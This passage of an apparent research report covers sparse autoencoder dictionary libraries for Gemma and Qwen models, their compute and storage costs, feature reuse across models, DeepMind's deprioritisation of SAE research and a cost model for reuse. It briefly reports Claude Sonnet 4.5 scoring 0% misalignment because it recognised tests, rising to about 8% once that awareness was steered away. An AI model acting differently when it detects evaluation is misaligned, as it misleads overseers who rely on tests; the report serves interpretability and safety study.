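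The three places are the attention heads' output, the feedforward block's output, and the residual stream. Both Google libraries have million-feature dictionaries for only a few layers of each model. Gemma Scope 2 also has transcoders, which predict a feedforward block's output from its input, and crosscoders that span several layers of one model.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that building the library took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes (PiB) of activations, or some 22 million gigabytes. Google DeepMind (2024) put the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used to generate some of that model's training data. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million features in total. Including versions at other sparsity levels, there are over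 2,000 dictionaries.

Most of the compute and storage for a full library goes to covering every layer, so a team that needs only one layer would use a small fraction of it. Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds when training a dictionary of 131,000 features, so a run over 8 billion tokens takes about a day. The activations for one location in Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes.

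Lieberum and colleagues stored the language model's activations because they estimate that storing them for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Stored activations let a team retrain dictionaries with new settings, but they come from only one version of one model. After the model changes, they are useful mainly as reference data for methods such as SharedSAE.

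According to Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters for the second library. That is about five times the storage used for the first.

The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides two dictionaries for each of 272 layers across seven models, for a total of 544 dictionaries and about 37 million features. Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers, and each of its dictionaries has about 82,000 features on 5,120-dimensional activations. A set with one dictionary per layer therefore has about 54 billion parameters, twice as many as the model.

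### New dictionaries, mostly the old recipe

Google did not reuse its Gemma 2 dictionaries for Gemma 3. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) started the single-layer dictionaries for the base models from random weights, and reused trained dictionaries only within the same model. They copied the base dictionaries to start the chat versions, then trained the copies further on real user prompts and Gemma's own answers. They started the crosscoders with features from the single-layer dictionaries.

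The Qwen team also trained a separate dictionary for every layer of every model. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B have their own sets, even though both models have 4,096-dimensional activations and dictionaries of about 65,000 features. Both sets are public, so researchers could use them to test how well a linear map carries features between two generations of one model family.

Other groups have trained more dictionaries for the same model families. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a set for the chat versions of Qwen3, which are closer to what people use than the base versions Qwen-Scope covers. The new set also includes dictionaries for the outputs of the attention heads and feedforward blocks, while Qwen-Scope has them only for the residual stream. Its training text is open, which makes the training easier to reproduce than with Qwen's private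 data. The paper lists both Gemma Scope libraries as trained on private data too, so outsiders who have the model weights still can't repeat the original training runs exactly.

Much of the training recipe did carry over. McDougall and colleagues say they largely kept the method of the first Gemma Scope:

| Setting | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE design | JumpReLU | JumpReLU |
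| Learning rate | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Sparsity penalty | Grows with the number of active features | Grows with the distance from a target number |
| Steps to phase in the penalty | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Nested (Matryoshka) training | No | Yes |
| Text for testing the fit | 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens | 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens |

The new penalty lets the experimenter choose how many features should be active, instead of searching for a penalty weight that gives that number.

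The change to Matryoshka training could make later reuse harder. Google DeepMind says the technique helps SAEs find more useful concepts and fixes some flaws in the first library. But Choi and colleagues compared five methods on Pythia 160M, and Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest decoder agreement across seeds. That result comes from small dictionaries on a small model, so it may not apply to Gemma 3.

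Default SAE training settings can work on models that the settings' designers never tried. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports training SAEs for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B with the defaults of sparsify, an open program. The only choice specific to these models was which layers to use.

The same software can also be used with different dictionary libraries. Google's download page for one set of chat dictionaries, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, has instructions for loading them with SAELens, an open program that also loads dictionaries for GPT-2. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, hosts demonstrations of both Gemma libraries. Researchers were still using the *SAEBench* tests in 2026, for instance on Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled GPT-2 dictionary.

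The method for scoring labels changed between the two Gemma releases. The first used human raters and a test of how well a language model could predict a feature's activations from its label. For the second, McDougall and colleagues had a model judge which excerpts made the feature fire. A team therefore can't directly compare the published label scores from the two releases, though it could rescore the old features with the new method.

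### What reusable features would be for

Researchers disagree about how valuable a lasting dictionary would be. Song and colleagues want features that recur reliably so that researchers can build on earlier labels instead of starting again after each run. Paulo and Belrose expect less, because they see an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up activations rather than the list of features the model truly uses. On that view, a team might keep an old dictionary because people and tools already depend on it, but would have no reason to think its features are more correct than new ones.

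The Qwen team calls its SAEs reusable, meaning one dictionary can serve several tasks on the same model. One task was to stop models from switching unexpectedly into another language. For each language, the team scored every feature by its average activation on that language minus its average on other languages. It then fine-tuned the model with an extra loss term that held down the activations of the highest-scoring features. The share of answers that switched to Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 0.96% to 0.66% on Qwen3-8B.

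The team tested the method on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, and in most settings it cut switching by more than half. The features were different in each model, but the team could use the same scoring rule and the same texts in each language. Researchers can therefore find the feature for a concept in a new dictionary without matching it to the old one, provided the concept is easy to illustrate with examples.

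### DeepMind's decision to lower the priority of SAE research

In 2025, a Google DeepMind group that included several of Gemma Scope's builders announced that it was making fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks not in the training set.

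An ordinary linear probe on the full activation was nearly perfect on both sets. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, the probe fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction did worse than one on the original activation, which suggests the SAE discards information the task needs.

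Other groups had found similar problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple baselines did as well as SAEs on several tasks, including finding spurious correlations in data. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them, though they still expected SAEs to help explore unexplained behaviour. In their own project, SAE features had revealed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets.

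Smith and colleagues also found that continuing to train a base dictionary on chat data worked about as well as training a new chat dictionary, so they recommend continued training by default. They suggest accepting somewhat worse SAEs to lower the upfront cost.

The DeepMind team explained the decision further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. They describe SAEs as a powerful tool for discovering things nobody was looking for, but think a researcher who already knows what to study is better off building a dataset for it.

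In one of its examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not do better. A team can compute such a vector again for every new model, so it has little reason to preserve an old feature for this purpose.

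The same month, Google released the larger Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about research into new SAE designs and more interested in applications such as debugging strange behaviour. Anthropic has also continued to work on SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and describes a new variant.

### The case for keeping labelled features

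Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with how Smith and colleagues framed their results. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, a probe on a few features might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. The experiment would then test whether a classifier improves when it relies on a few concepts, which isn't a question about SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the probing results were only one of several reasons for the decision, along with missing features and failures on other tasks.

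Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from cases where a team lacks data that isolates the behaviour it cares about. His example is a classifier that is trained to recognise people's professions from biographies and learns to use gender as a cue. If no labelled data separates gender from profession, a probe can't learn the difference, but a person who reads the feature labels can still find the gender features and remove them. Marks concedes that simply deleting gendered words also did well. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often if a team put enough effort into collecting data.

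The disagreement affects whether a team should try to make its dictionary reusable. A new dictionary may be better if the team mainly wants to discover concepts, because an old one has no features for those that only the new model learned. If the team mainly wants to monitor a known behaviour, a probe takes fewer resources to build than a dictionary and often works better. An old dictionary is most useful in cases like the one Marks describes, where a person has checked what particular features mean and a tool depends on those checks.

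### Whether AI will make rebuilding cheap

A team might also decide not to preserve its dictionaries because AI systems could soon train and label new ones cheaply. Labelling is already much cheaper than it was. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the Llama price, labelling all 30 million features in Gemma Scope would cost about $26,000. The labels would still need checking, because Heap and colleagues found that labels for SAEs trained on random networks can also score well.

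Early evidence suggests that AI can improve SAEs. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher left Claude working overnight on a benchmark with artificial data. The F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed detections, rose from 0.88 to 0.95. With occasional human input, it reached 0.97 within another day, matching a supervised probe. Claude got part of the gain by adapting a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2010.

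An agent that tries many ideas on one benchmark can find some that work only on that benchmark, so the gains need testing on real language models. The gains are also in SAE quality, and better designs still require running the language model over billions of tokens and storing the activations.

### A cost model with invented figures

A simple model shows when building for reuse pays. Let $R$ be the cost of rebuilding a library for each new model, $A$ the cost of adapting the old one instead, and $C$ the extra cost of making the original library reusable. Over $n$ later model releases, reuse pays if

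$$n(R - A) > C$$

All the figures below are invented, and only their ratios matter.

| Case | $R$ | $A$ | $C$ | Saving per release | Releases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | 150 | 70 | 3 |
| Rebuilding gets cheaper | 40 | 30 | 150 | 10 | 16 |
| Adapting gets cheaper too | 40 | 12 | 150 | 28 | 6 |
| All three costs fall by 60% | 40 | 12 | 60 | 28 | 3 |
| Rebuilding costs less than adapting | 25 | 30 | 150 | −5 | Never |

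In the first row, reuse saves 140 over two releases, just short of the 150 invested, so it pays off from the third. In the second row, 15 releases save exactly 150, so reuse pays off only from the sixteenth. Cheap AI labour doesn't change the case for reuse if all three costs fall by the same proportion. If $C$ stays at 150 while adapting and rebuilding get cheaper at the same rate, reuse takes six releases to pay off instead of three. The case weakens further if rebuilding gets cheaper faster than adapting, which could happen if AI systems take over training and labelling while people still check by hand whether old features have changed their meaning. But a rebuilt library also needs some hand checks, and $R$ should include their cost.

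Adapting can also fail. If it fails with probability $p$ and the team then has to rebuild anyway, the expected saving per release becomes $(1-p)R - A$. With the figures in the first row and a 30% chance of failure, the saving falls to 40 and reuse breaks even after four releases. At a 70% chance of failure, the saving is zero.

Conditions for reuse are much better within one model's lineage than in the table. An ordinary dictionary trained on the base model can also serve the chat model, so $C$ is close to zero. $A$ can also be small, as with the short repair of Mistral's base dictionary. But if the new model was trained separately, adapting a dictionary may not save any compute, as with SharedSAE. Any saving then has to come from checks and tools the team doesn't need to redo.

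A dictionary can also fail to transfer between models in the same lineage, as with Gemma v1, where the base model's dictionary was useless on the chat model. Before deciding whether to adapt or rebuild a dictionary, a team could measure its fit on a small sample, which would take far less compute than either option.

### From tested models to frontier models

The largest models in these libraries are Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and frontier models are probably much larger. Storage would not rule out a full library for a frontier model. For a hypothetical model with 100 layers, 10,000-dimensional activations and three places to cover in each layer, storing 8 billion activations for every place would take 96 petabytes, somewhat less than Google stored for Gemma Scope 2. A frontier model would probably also need larger dictionaries, which tend to share fewer features across seeds.

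Gemma Scope 2 allows a better test of this trend. For some layers of each model, including the 27B, Google published extra dictionaries trained with different seeds, all at one combination of size and sparsity. Anyone can match features across them without training new dictionaries, although there are too few seeds to estimate precisely how likely a feature is to reappear.

Closed weights are a further obstacle, because only the developer can collect a closed model's activations. OpenAI's own researchers wrote the reports on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and outsiders can't retrain those dictionaries with other seeds or run them on the next model. Even the developer would have to decide whether to pay for enough training runs to measure how many features recur.

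Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which each token uses only some of the model's parameters. Qwen-Scope covers two of them, with 30 and 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any token. Their activations have 2,048 dimensions, as Qwen3-1.7B's do, so a dictionary with the same number of features needs no more parameters than one for that model. The Qwen team also trained dictionaries for them with 64 times as many features as dimensions, compared with 16 times for the other models, to capture finer detail. Whether features recur across seeds or generations in such models is an open question.

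Long reasoning is harder to test with the standard methods. Lieberum and colleagues measured the dictionaries' fit on sequences of 1,024 tokens. For the residual stream in the middle of Gemma 2 9B, the reconstruction error rose with a token's position, steeply at first and then more slowly. A reasoning model can write many thousands of tokens before it answers, and the published curves don't extend that far. The dictionaries also did best on formulaic maths problems and worst on multilingual European parliamentary debates. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team says that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with large models, agents and long chains of thought.

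A frontier model may also be out of date before its library is ready. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and its library nine months later. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, about a year before the Qwen-Scope report. If a developer replaces its main model every few months, a library that takes this long would always describe an earlier model. Adapting an existing library would then be attractive because it's faster, even if it costs as much as rebuilding.

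Some parts of a library have more direct evidence at or near frontier scale than others. For directions, the main evidence is that OpenAI's dictionary for the GPT-4o base model still worked on the chat version and on fine-tuned copies. But GPT-4o is no longer a frontier model, and those versions all derive from the same base model. The experiments that moved a dictionary between separately trained models used models with at most 9 billion parameters.

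The evidence on labels from GPT-4o covers only a handful of features that researchers examined closely, such as the toxic persona feature. No one has measured how many labels in a whole library stay accurate for a model of that scale.

The training recipe has the strongest support. Gao and colleagues used the TopK design on both GPT-2 and GPT-4, and the Qwen team took its loss term for dead features, with the same weight, from that work. This shows that a recipe can produce a working dictionary at large scale, but not that it will produce the same features each time.

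Test sets are easy to run on any model, but the published *SAEBench* results come from small open models. The Sonnet 4.5 case shows that a test can stop measuring what it was built to when a more capable model recognises it as a test. A team that reuses old test texts on a frontier model should check whether the model treats them as a test, since that could change which features fire.
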